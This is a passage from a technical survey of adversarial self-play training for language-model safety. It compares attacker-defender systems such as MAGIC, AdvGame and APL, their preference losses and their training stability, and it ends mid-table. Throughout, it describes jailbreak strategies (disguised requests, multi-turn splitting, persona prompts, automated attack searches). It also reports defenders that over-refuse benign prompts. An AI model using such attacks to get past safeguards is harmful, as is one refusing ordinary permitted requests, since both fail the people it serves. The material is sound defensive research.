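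*Reflections and Fragments* extends the adapters to conversations of several turns, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. Its judge also distinguishes attacks that the defender refused from prompts that posed no real threat, so an attacker's mistake does not count as good defence. On held-out requests, Qwen3.6 failed 17.0% of the time with neither adapter, 29.0% against the trained attacker, and 7.7% when the trained defender faced the untrained attacker. For Gemma 4, the figures were 63.0%, 74.3% and 48.5%. Separate adapters therefore strengthened both roles in larger models as well, but the main comparison had no shared-weight version, so it cannot show whether separating the weights was responsible.

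### MAGIC: two complete models

*MAGIC* trains the attacker and defender as two complete models with no shared weights. It first fine-tunes the attacker on supervised examples, because an ordinary chat model mostly declines when asked to rewrite harmful requests. Some of the examples come from SorryBench, a public dataset containing 8,800 disguised versions of 440 plain harmful requests, which cover 20 rewriting strategies. SorryBench lacks the reasoning that leads from each plain request to its disguised version, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it. Another 20,000 examples show how to make a benign request look suspicious.

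The two models are then trained in turns with GRPO on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 benign seeds. Each phase compares several attempts by the model being trained, while the other model stays frozen. While the defender is trained, the attacker writes one prompt per seed and the defender generates several replies to it. While the attacker is trained, it generates several prompts per seed and the defender answers each one once.

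Unlike Self-RedTeam, *MAGIC* gives the attacker no reward for staying faithful to the seed. The seed's label determines whether the defender should have refused. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into an innocent question and the defender answers it, the defender loses the refusal part of its reward and the attacker gains it. This gives the attacker some reason to abandon the original request and can teach the defender to refuse innocent questions.

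The attack success rates for the 7B Qwen2.5 model include results for TAP, which searches through a branching tree of rewrites, and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies as it goes.

| Test | Judge | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | Qwen3Guard | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
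| HarmBench, plain requests | Qwen3Guard | 25.0% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | GPT-4o | 25.6% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| HarmBench, PAIR | GPT-4o | 44.4% | 31.9% | 25.3% |
| HarmBench, TAP | GPT-4o | 63.8% | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 66.9% | 54.7% |

*MAGIC* performs better in every comparison, but its lead is much smaller when GPT-4o is the judge than when the judge is Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied its training rewards. The two judges give similar results for the original model's replies to plain HarmBench requests, but for the trained defender, GPT-4o flags about seven times as many failures as Qwen3Guard. Unless the two tests differed in some other way, the Qwen3Guard figures make the defender look safer than it is. *DARWIN* (2026) reports a later test in which an attack that keeps adding new strategies succeeded against the released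 defenders over 92% of the time.

Separate weights may have contributed to the lead over Self-RedTeam, but the warm start, alternating schedule, optimiser or classifier may have too. The classifier alone probably accounts for little of the lead, because when Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam with Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, its failure rate on WildJailbreak fell only from 48.9% to 44.1%.

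The defender unexpectedly failed less often on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts when the attacker was a base model with no warm start (8.0%, compared with 19.8% for the full method). But it also answered fewer of the disguised benign prompts (87.6%, compared with 96.8%). This suggests that training against a skilled attacker mainly taught the defender to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. That is arguably more valuable than a lower failure rate, since any model can become safer by refusing more.

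The two projects also reached different conclusions about whether the defender should reason before replying. Without the extra supervised training, Self-RedTeam's Llama defender answered 52.8% of disguised benign prompts when it had no hidden reasoning and 85.2% when it did. In *MAGIC*, requiring the 7B Qwen2.5 defender to reason cut compliance on XSTest from 94.5% to 70.0%, so only the attacker reasons in the final version.

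Other systems with separate models also prepare the attacker in advance. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) train the attacker alone, first on single prompts and then on conversations, before the defender starts to learn. In controlled experiments for GPT-Red, OpenAI started the attacker from an internal model trained only to be helpful and the defender from a smaller GPT-5 series model. Players that share weights must instead start from the same model and be the same size.

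### The case for one model

The most practical reason to share weights is to save memory. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so one model with 7 billion weights needs about 112 gigabytes and two need 224, not counting memory for the text they process. Self-RedTeam needs no more memory than ordinary training of the defender alone, but takes 44–48% longer because it also generates new prompts. Sharing saves much less memory when the two players are adapters on the same frozen base model. A frozen 7-billion-weight model takes about 14 gigabytes, and two adapters of 80 million weights each would add less than 3.

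The effect of sharing weights on stability is harder to judge. La Malfa and colleagues concede that sharing makes training more stable, and some of their own adapters collapsed. Liu and colleagues switched from Llama to Qwen without changing the learning rate, batch size or KL weight. Their shared model had to stay stable in two opposed roles, but the KL penalty and supervised examples may have helped as much as sharing weights did.

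One argument for sharing weights is that what a model learns in one role may help it in the other. A model that has learned to disguise requests may find disguised requests easier to recognize, and an attacker that starts from the defender's weights may be well placed to find the defender's weaknesses. This is plausible, and Self-RedTeam's results at 14B are compatible with it. But testing it would require varying only whether the weights are shared, with the same algorithm, seeds, classifier and number of trainable weights, and none of the comparisons above does this.

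Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also put both roles in one model and add a memory of past failures. Their system, Safety Self-Play, has a judge score each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). It converts the score into an attacker's reward between 0 and 1, and the defender's reward is 1 minus the attacker's. It stores seeds on which the attacker did badly in one pool and prompts on which the defender did badly in another. To choose which item $i$ to replay, it uses the priority

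$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the item's latest reward, $n_i$ the number of times the system has replayed it, $N$ the number of items in the pool, and $c$ a constant. The first term favours failures that remain serious, and the second favours items that have had few replays. Once the model does well enough on an item, the system removes it from the pool.

Six kinds of attack succeeded 39% to 95% of the time against the original 7B Qwen2.5 model, and 1.3% to 3.0% of the time after this training. However, all 5,000 training seeds were harmful, and the defender gets the full reward for refusing, so the game itself gives it no incentive to answer anything. A low attack success rate is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement here than in a system with benign seeds.

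Sharing a model also creates a problem at release, because the public receives a defender that has been trained to write attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest adding instructions that block the attacker's template, monitoring output with a safety classifier, and restricting access to the weights. A developer with separate models or adapters can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

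## Joint training on pairwise preferences

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC compute rewards from labels such as harmful or harmless, refusal or answer. Two replies with the same labels get the same reward, even if one is plainly better. For example, if a user makes a disguised request for a restaurant's secret soup recipe, the restaurant's chatbot might refuse curtly, or it might decline and explain how to make an ordinary stock. Both replies would be labelled harmless refusals, but a judge that reads both can still pick the better one, and that preference can be used for training.

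### From comparisons to a loss

The usual link between choices and training is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their games. It gives each reply a hidden score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time.

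A developer could fit a scoring model to many such choices and then run reinforcement learning on its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both steps. Their method, DPO, follows from a short derivation:

1. As before, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ is $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.
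2. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$.
3. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for both replies, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.
4. The Bradley-Terry formula now contains only probabilities that language models can compute. Putting the model in training, $\pi$, in place of $\pi^*$ and making the judge's choices as probable as possible gives the loss.

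For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at one half and shrinks as training moves the model's probabilities toward the judge's ranking. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to 0.12 once the odds of the winner against the loser have grown by a factor of about 500 million. In long texts, small changes per token can produce factors of this size. For example, making every token of a 200-token reply 10% more likely multiplies the reply's probability by nearly 200 million.

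Like a policy gradient, this loss needs only the log-probabilities of finished texts, so the judge can be any model. Unlike GRPO, it produces an update even when every sample would earn the same reward, because a judge that has to choose always picks a winner, though its choice is noise when the two replies are equally good.

Rafailov and colleagues trained on a fixed set of comparisons, which suits joint training badly because both the prompts and the replies keep changing. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier studies found much stronger results when developers collected new pairs from the updated model in every round.

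### One step of AdvGame

AdvGame, the system of *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, collects new pairs at every step and uses them to train an attacker and a defender with separate weights. Each model exists in two versions, the latest weights and a moving average of recent weights, and the averaged version writes all the text. A step starts from 32 seeds and treats each one as follows:

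1. The attacker writes two prompts from the seed.
2. A faithfulness judge checks whether each prompt still asks for what the seed asked for.
3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt, without seeing the seed.
4. A judge picks the better reply to each prompt. For a harmful seed, the better reply is the one that deflects more, and for a benign seed it is the one that complies more. The winner and loser form a training pair for the defender.
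5. If both prompts are faithful, a judge compares the winning reply to one prompt with the winning reply to the other, using the opposite criterion. The prompt that did more damage wins. If only one prompt is faithful, it wins automatically, and if neither is, the seed produces no pair.
6. The two models compute separate losses from their pairs and update their latest weights.
7. Both moving averages take in the new weights. At the end of training, the averages are the finished models.

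One seed can therefore yield four replies, two pairs for the defender and one for the attacker.

The judge reads both replies and rates each from 0 to 10. The higher rating wins, but the size of the gap does not affect the loss. On the scale for deflection, a direct answer or unreadable text gets 0 to 2, a flat refusal 3 to 5, and a reply that engages with the subject while withholding the details 8 to 10. The judge is instructed to apply this scale even to innocent questions. In one example from the instructions, a reply about chocolate cake loses marks for hinting at the oven temperature.

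This makes the judge's task easier because the seed's label already indicates whether a request is harmful. But a wrong label in the seed collection trains the defender to do the wrong thing, no matter how good the judge is.

### Judging the attacker on the better reply

Step 5 could have used any reply to each prompt, but it uses the winner because the same update is about to make that reply more likely. The attacker therefore trains against a slightly improved defender, and gets less credit for failures that the defender is already learning to avoid. Paulus and colleagues borrowed the idea from "optimistic" algorithms for computing equilibria, and found that it gave a slightly better defender.

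This rule concentrates training on reliable attacks. Suppose one disguise gets the soup recipe in 90% of replies, another in 50% and a third in 10%. The better of two replies contains the recipe only if both do, which happens 81% of the time for the first disguise, 25% for the second and 1% for the third. Occasional failures by the defender therefore have little effect on training, although a user can resend a prompt until it works.

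The attacker's loss also departs from its derivation, which averages the difference in score between two prompts over the replies they might get. Training uses only the winner of each comparison. Suppose prompt A scores 4 points higher than prompt B 40% of the time and 2 points lower otherwise. On average A is ahead by 0.4, which the derivation converts to a 60% chance of winning. But if each difference is converted to a chance of winning before averaging, A wins only 46% of comparisons, so training would favour B. Training can therefore favour a mild attack over one that seldom works but does great damage when it does.

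### A squared loss in place of Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a judge that always prefers one reply to another, because no finite difference in reward gives a 100% chance of winning. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that DPO would then drive the losing reply's probability to zero regardless of the KL weight. This matters in practice because datasets often contain only one verdict per pair, so the preferred reply appears to win every time.

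Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning instead of a hidden score. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always keeps some force. The loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\frac{1}{\beta^2}\left(m-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the same margin as in DPO's loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, but this one starts to rise again once $m$ passes one half. If only two replies are possible and one wins a share $p$ of comparisons, DPO multiplies its odds under the reference model by $\big(p/(1-p)\big)^{1/\beta}$, while IPO multiplies them by $e^{(p-1/2)/\beta}$. For $\beta=0.1$ the factors are:

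| Share of comparisons won | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 |
| 80% | about 1 million | 20 |
| 99% | about $10^{20}$ | 134 |
| 100% | no limit | 148 |

IPO also works when the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of hidden scores can produce such a cycle, but each reply still has a definite probability of being preferred to a randomly chosen alternative.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, proved that when the pairs come from the model being trained, the minimum of the IPO loss is a Nash equilibrium. The game is between two copies of one policy, each trying to write the text that the judge prefers. In AdvGame's squared-loss version, the attacker and defender therefore each compete against a copy of themselves as well as against each other. The theory requires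 each player to train against the other's equilibrium policy, which is unknown, so Paulus and colleagues use the current averaged model instead.

Calandriello and colleagues proposed sampling from a mixture of the current model and the reference model. They call this variant IPO-MD, after the mirror-descent algorithm behind it. Standard text-generation software does not support such mixtures, so AdvGame uses averaged weights instead and keeps the "MD" label in the names AdvGame-DPO-MD and AdvGame-IPO-MD.

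In a test by Calandriello and colleagues on article summaries, a judge model preferred online IPO's output to online DPO's 61% of the time. The model they trained had only 770 million parameters, and the two losses behaved similarly at small KL weights. AdvGame uses a KL weight of 0.1, the smallest they tried for these losses, so a large difference between its two versions would be surprising.

### Results on fixed prompts

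Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the plain harmful and benign requests in WildJailbreak, holding back a fifth for validation. Each run used 16 H200 GPUs, eight to generate text and eight to update the weights, and stopped after 48 hours or 1,000 steps. In the Qwen runs, Qwen2.5-32B was the judge.

GPT-4o graded the final tests, so the results do not depend on the judge that guided training. The figures below are the share of disguised harmful prompts that led to a harmful reply. The prompts all predate the tests, and nobody adapted them to these defenders.

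| Model | Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% |
| | AdvGame-DPO-MD | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| | AdvGame-IPO-MD | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 29.7% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 9.8% |
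| | AdvGame-DPO-MD | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 2.1% |
| | AdvGame-IPO-MD | 9.6% | 6.3% | 43.3% | 1.5% |

On Qwen, AdvGame removes most of the failures that Self-RedTeam leaves, and its advantage comes from disguised prompts. On HarmBench's plain requests, the DPO version and Self-RedTeam perform almost equally for both models, at 3.1% and 3.8%. The two AdvGame losses give similar results, so avoiding the Bradley-Terry assumption made little difference to safety here.

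Training on preferences may not explain the whole gain. AdvGame also has separate weights, swapped payoffs and a larger judge, and it can use far more computing power. Its time limit allows 768 processor-hours per run, while the Self-RedTeam runs that Liu and colleagues describe took between 8 and 16.

The Llama defender was weakest against the persona prompts in DAN. It still failed on 42.0% of them, compared with 49.3% before training, and did worse than Self-RedTeam. Such prompts are not inherently hard to resist, since Paulus and colleagues tested three other defences, built on the closely related Llama 3 8B, and none failed on more than 1% of DAN. The Llama defender probably did badly because the Llama attacker seldom wrote prompts of this type. Paulus and colleagues consider this attacker the weaker of their two, and they blame its narrow range for the Llama defender answering only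 69.9% of disguised benign prompts, compared with 94.4% for the Qwen defender.

Published samples illustrate the kind of deflection the judge rewards. In one, the attacker posed as a researcher and asked for patients' medical records. The trained Qwen defender said it could not provide them and explained how to apply for access through a health authority and an ethics board.

### Taking the signal from the defender's own probabilities

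AdvGame needs a judge because it has to assess replies that nobody has seen before. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, avoid this by never sampling replies during training. Their method, APL, starts from a public dataset in which every prompt has two replies and a human verdict on which is less harmful. The attacker looks for a rewrite $x'$ that makes the defender favour the worse reply $y^-$ over the better one $y^+$:

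$$R(x')=\log\frac{\pi_D(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_D(y^+\mid x')}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x')}.$$

The second term discounts prompts that would also have misled the reference model. In each of 30 rounds, the attacker rewrites each of 1,024 prompts eight times. The rewrites with the highest and lowest $R$ become a DPO pair for the attacker. The defender then trains with DPO on the best rewrite, with $y^+$ as the winner and $y^-$ as the loser. A run takes about eight hours on two to four A100 processors.

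When $\alpha=1$, $R$ equals $-m/\beta$, where $m$ is the margin in the defender's own loss. The attacker is then trained to find the prompts on which that loss is largest, as in the min-max problem. But the defender begins as a copy of the reference model, so $R$ is zero for every prompt in the first round and the attacker gets no training signal. That may be why $\alpha=1$ gave the worst results of the values Wang and colleagues tried before settling on 0.2.

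The signal takes little compute and gives the attacker no classifier to exploit, but it measures harm only indirectly. A rewrite can make $y^-$ more likely than $y^+$ while the defender remains very unlikely to write either. Both replies were also written for the original prompt and may not fit the rewrite, and APL has no faithfulness check to keep the rewrite close to the original.

Even so, the defender improved on attacks it had not trained on. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench for Mistral 7B, scored by HarmBench's classifier. The third column shows results when the attacker is never updated, and the fourth shows results when a trained reward model replaces $R$.

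| Attack | Original | DPO, no attacker | APL, untrained attacker | APL, reward model | APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 56.25% | 32.50% | 31.25% | 22.50% | 11.25% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 46.25% | 33.00% | 30.50% | 23.25% | 16.00% |
| Rewrites guided by past successes | 43.75% | 33.75% | 37.50% | 22.50% | 23.75% |
| Appended strings | 67.50% | 58.75% | 55.00% | 48.75% | 41.25% |

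Ordinary preference training accounts for a good part of the improvement. Adding an untrained attacker helps little, but training the attacker makes a clear difference on all four attacks. APL's advantage over the version with a reward model is less certain. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare each defender's replies with the original model's, and APL won 83.3% of the time against 76.7% for the reward-model version. That is a difference of four prompts out of only 60, and they chose $\alpha$ by the same measure. On Llama 3 8B, which was already much safer, most of the gains were small.

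APL trains on no benign prompts, so nothing in the game rewards the model for answering. Mistral's refusals on XSTest rose from 20.00% to 40.89%, and Wang and colleagues list false refusals among the method's limitations. They describe these figures as shares of the 250 safe prompts, but 40.89% of 250 is not a whole number. The figure matches 184 of the 450 prompts in the full test, which includes 200 unsafe ones, and nearly all their other XSTest figures fit 450 as well. If the figures cover the full test, a perfect model would refuse only the unsafe prompts, or 44.4%, and many of Mistral's added refusals may have been correct.

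## Why joint training becomes unstable and what steadies it

Each model is trained to improve against its current opponent, so when both change at once, their updates may not produce overall progress. The attacker and defender can cycle through the same strategies, or their oscillations can grow until training diverges. The rewards can also become identical for every sampled text, which leaves the models nothing to learn from. A model can also collapse and write nonsense. A remedy for one of these failures can worsen another.

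### Two players that circle each other

The restaurant chatbot with two disguises is enough to produce cycling. Suppose the defender watches for disguise A with probability $\tfrac12+x$ and for disguise B otherwise, while the attacker uses disguise B with probability $\tfrac12+y$ and disguise A otherwise. The recipe leaks when the attacker uses the disguise that the defender isn't watching for, which has probability

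$$(\tfrac12+x)(\tfrac12+y)+(\tfrac12-x)(\tfrac12-y)=\tfrac12+2xy.$$

Without constants, the objective is $f=xy$. The defender chooses $x$ to minimise it, and the attacker chooses $y$ to maximise it. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$, where both choose evenly at random.

Gradient training moves each player a small step $\eta$ in the direction that helps it most:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x-\eta y,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y+\eta x.$$

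Both players here respond to the other's old position, and the squared distance from equilibrium grows at every step:

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, 100 steps multiply the distance by $1.01^{50}$, or about 1.64. The players spiral outward even though each moves in the direction that improves its own objective. With $\eta=0.01$, 1,000 steps still increase the distance, but only by 5%.

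Taking turns stops the spiral because the attacker responds to the defender's new position instead of its old one. The quantity $x^2-\eta xy+y^2$ then stays constant, so the two follow a closed loop around the equilibrium and never reach it. A player's gradient in this game depends only on its opponent's position, so ten steps in a row are the same as one step ten times as long. Long turns can therefore make the swings grow again, which happens at $\eta=0.1$ when each turn has more than 20 steps.

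A penalty on each player turns the spiral inward. Adding $0.05x^2-0.05y^2$ to $f$ charges both players for moving away from zero, and the simultaneous updates become

$$x_{\text{new}}=0.99x-0.1y,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=0.99y+0.1x.$$

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by $0.99^2+0.1^2=0.9901$, and 100 steps shrink the distance to about 0.61 of its starting value.

A KL penalty works in much the same way, because it is roughly quadratic near the reference model. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

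$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}F\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly each change of weights alters the probabilities of the model's texts. The penalty therefore does little to damp changes that hardly affect the texts in training, although such changes may matter on other prompts.

The example also overstates how well a KL penalty works, because the example's penalty is lowest exactly at the equilibrium, whereas a KL penalty is lowest at the model from which training started. If the example measured the penalty from $x=y=0.3$, the players would settle near $x=-0.03$, $y=0.03$. With a penalty ten times as heavy, they would settle much faster, but at $x=0$, $y=0.3$, where the attacker still uses disguise B 80% of the time, as its reference model does. A heavy KL penalty can make training look stable just by keeping the models close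 to where they started.

### What the proofs about GANs cover

Researchers developed most of this theory for generative adversarial networks (GANs). In *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied a GAN with one weight per player. The generator always produces the same number $\theta$, the real data are always 0, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope $\psi$. In its simplest form the objective is $\theta\psi$, the same game as above. They proved that simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium at every learning rate, unless training starts exactly there. In their experiments, alternating updates cycled with no sign of convergence.

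*Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) proved that, under certain conditions, simultaneous GAN updates that start near an equilibrium approach it exponentially fast. The original GAN can meet these conditions, but the Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant with a different objective, cannot and may cycle forever. Mescheder and colleagues showed that one of the conditions matters a great deal in practice, because it fails when the data occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible images, as real photographs probably do.

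They also proved that several kinds of regularisation restore local convergence. One adds noise to the images, and another penalises the discriminator, but not the generator, for having a steep slope at the data. Penalising only one player also works in the worked game, where a term of $-0.1y^2$ for the attacker alone pulls both players inward at almost the same rate as penalising each of them half as much. The non-zero-sum objective that GAN developers usually prefer helps too, but Mescheder and colleagues found that it converges extremely slowly in their example.

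Optimistic updates need no penalty at all. Each player extrapolates from its opponent's last two positions and responds to where the opponent is heading:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta\,(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\,(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

In the worked game with $\eta=0.1$, this also shrinks the distance to about 0.61 in 100 steps, without moving the equilibrium. AdvGame uses a loose version of the idea when it judges the attacker on the defender's better reply, but it doesn't extrapolate the gradients, so this calculation doesn't apply to it.

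Unequal learning rates are a less reliable remedy. They are meant to let one player learn fast enough to stay close to its best response. In the worked game, the spiral grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta_x\eta_y}$ per step, which exceeds 1 for any two learning rates. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that unequal rates did not help in their example. Heusel and colleagues had proved convergence for such rates in 2017, but their proof assumes that the faster player's best weights change continuously as the slower player learns. That assumption fails in Mescheder and colleagues' example, where the discriminator has no best slope away from equilibrium because a steeper one is always better.

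A language-model attacker can break the same assumption. If disguise A works 51% of the time and disguise B 49%, the best unpenalised attacker always uses A, and a slight change in the defender can make it switch entirely to B. A KL penalty makes this switch more gradual. If the reference model uses both disguises equally often, the best attacker favours A by odds of $e^{0.02/\beta}$ to 1, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The odds are 1.2 to 1 at AdvGame's weight of 0.1 but 7.4 to 1 at Self-RedTeam's 0.01, so at the lower weight a tiny change in the defender still causes a large change in the attacker.

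Other parts of the theory transfer even less well. Most of these proofs describe behavior near an equilibrium, and nobody knows whether a chatbot starts training near one. They also assume exact gradients, while a language model learns from a few noisy samples per prompt. The slope penalty relies on making a small change to an image, which has no direct counterpart for a sentence. The result closest to language models concerns Nash-MD, the algorithm behind AdvGame's use of averaged weights. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* notes that Nash-MD provably converges to an equilibrium in a tabular setting, where the policy is a table with a separate probability for every text instead of a neural network.

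### When every attempt gets the same score

Training can also stall when every attack in a group gets the same reward. In GRPO, if eight attacks on the same seed all fail, each gets an advantage of zero. If one succeeds, it gets about 2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38.

Groups with mixed results become rare as one side starts winning more often. If each attack has a 10% chance of success, 57% of groups of eight contain both outcomes, but at a 1% chance fewer than 8% do. The defender loses its signal too, since eight safe replies to one prompt also tie. The KL penalty still applies to tied groups, so a long run of ties can slowly pull both models back towards their reference models.

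Self-RedTeam is less prone to this problem because it compares rewards across a whole batch, so eight failed attacks on one seed still get negative advantages if attacks on other seeds succeed.

Graded scores break ties, as pairwise judging does, but GRPO magnifies small differences between them. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, seven rewards of 0.10 and one of 0.11 produce the same advantages as seven failures and one success. If the extra 0.01 is only noise in the judge's score, GRPO trains the attacker on that noise as strongly as it would on a real success.

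### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging had the largest effect of any single change in AdvGame's tests. The averaged models normally write the training texts and become the finished models. Paulus and colleagues tried using the latest weights instead, and tested each option with GRPO and with the DPO loss. The first three numerical columns below show attack success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender. The last shows its score on Arena-Hard, a test of how well a model answers demanding ordinary requests.

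| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
| DPO, averaged weights | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| DPO, latest weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| DPO, averaged weights, replies scored singly | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| GRPO, latest weights | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |
| GRPO, averaged weights | 33.6% | 55.6% | 63.7% | 56.4 |

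Without averaging, the DPO defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak rises from 8.5% to 49.5%, which undoes about two-thirds of the benefit of training. The score for ordinary requests hardly changes. With GRPO, averaging hurts instead, leaving the defender worse than the untrained model on HarmBench and DAN.

The reversal probably comes from how each method uses old text. DPO compares the probabilities of two finished replies, and which model wrote them matters little. A policy gradient is correct only for text that the current model would write. GRPO allows for small differences by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the text was written. It also limits that ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, and once a good token passes the upper limit, the update stops raising its probability. Text from a model many updates old can therefore give a weak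 or misleading gradient.

How far AdvGame's average lags depends on the meaning of its rate, $\gamma=0.95$. The published formula is

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar\theta_t+\gamma\,\theta_{t+1},$$

with $\theta$ for the latest weights and $\bar\theta$ for the average. Read literally, this gives the newest weights 95% of the total, so the average is almost identical to the latest model. But Paulus and colleagues call 0.95 a decay rate, which normally means that 95% of the old average survives each step. The average would then lag by about 19 steps. This second reading fits the results much better, since an average that barely differed from the latest weights could hardly have cut the failure rate by 41 points. They report that a small search over other rates made little difference.

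AdvGame suggests that a model which trains on its own latest output may overfit to recent changes. The two-player game only partly supports averaging as a remedy. If the players circle the equilibrium and their positions are averaged only for the record, keeping 95% of the old average at each step, the average traces a circle less than half as wide as theirs. But AdvGame also trains each player against its opponent's average. In the two-player game this is harmful, because each player responds to where its opponent used to be, which is the opposite of an optimistic update. The players' distance from the equilibrium then grows about twentyfold in 100 steps, compared with 1.64 times without averaging.

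Averaging must therefore help AdvGame in some way that the simple game does not capture. It may smooth the noise of individual updates, or keep the training text closer to what the reference models would write. The improvement may also come mainly from releasing averaged weights at the end. The comparison does not separate these explanations, because removing the average changed both the model that wrote the training texts and the model that was tested.

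### The dispute over GRPO

Paulus and colleagues concluded that DPO and IPO suit joint training better than GRPO, whose rewards fluctuated widely during training. On Qwen, GRPO produced a defender that was too permissive, failing on 22.3% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, compared with 8.5% for DPO. On Llama 3.1, the GRPO defender failed on only 1.5% of these prompts but was far too cautious, answering 45.6% of disguised benign prompts, down from 98.8% before training.

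The Qwen comparison between DPO and GRPO also changes the judge. The GRPO version uses a judge that scores each reply on its own, while the main DPO version uses one that compares two replies. When DPO gets its preferences from single scores, it fails on 30.8% of WildJailbreak prompts, which is worse than GRPO, and the two are almost level on HarmBench. The judge may therefore account for much of GRPO's deficit. A pairwise judge made the GRPO defender safer but somewhat less useful. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning or better rewards might improve GRPO's results.

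*MAGIC* had already used GRPO to train separate attacker and defender models, starting from a prepared attacker and freezing one model while the other learned. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft then tested GRPO directly with AdvGRPO, which first trains the attacker alone for 200 steps. Both models then train for up to 500 steps, alternating every ten steps. The defender trains on equal parts attacks and plain benign requests.

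The rewards are graded and come from GPT-4.1. For the attack itself, the judge rates from 0 to 10 how well the reply matches the harmful request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), and the reward is

$$\frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}.$$

Because of the multiplication by $a$, a reply on another subject earns the attacker nothing. The attacker also earns a separate reward for how faithful and coherent its prompt is and how well it uses the assigned strategy, so it can still learn when every attack fails. Attackers that reason before writing get a further reward for staying on task in their reasoning. One of these, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, went from 0% to 79% success after training against GPT-4.1, measured on test requests from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. With only a yes-or-no attack reward, nearly all of its early groups would have tied on reward.

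When several rewards are added together, the one that varies most can outweigh the others. AdvGRPO therefore normalises each reward within its group before adding them, a technique known as GDPO. In the invented example below, only prompt 1 leads to anything harmful. The prompt reward counts half as much as the attack reward, as in AdvGRPO.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
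| Attack reward | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
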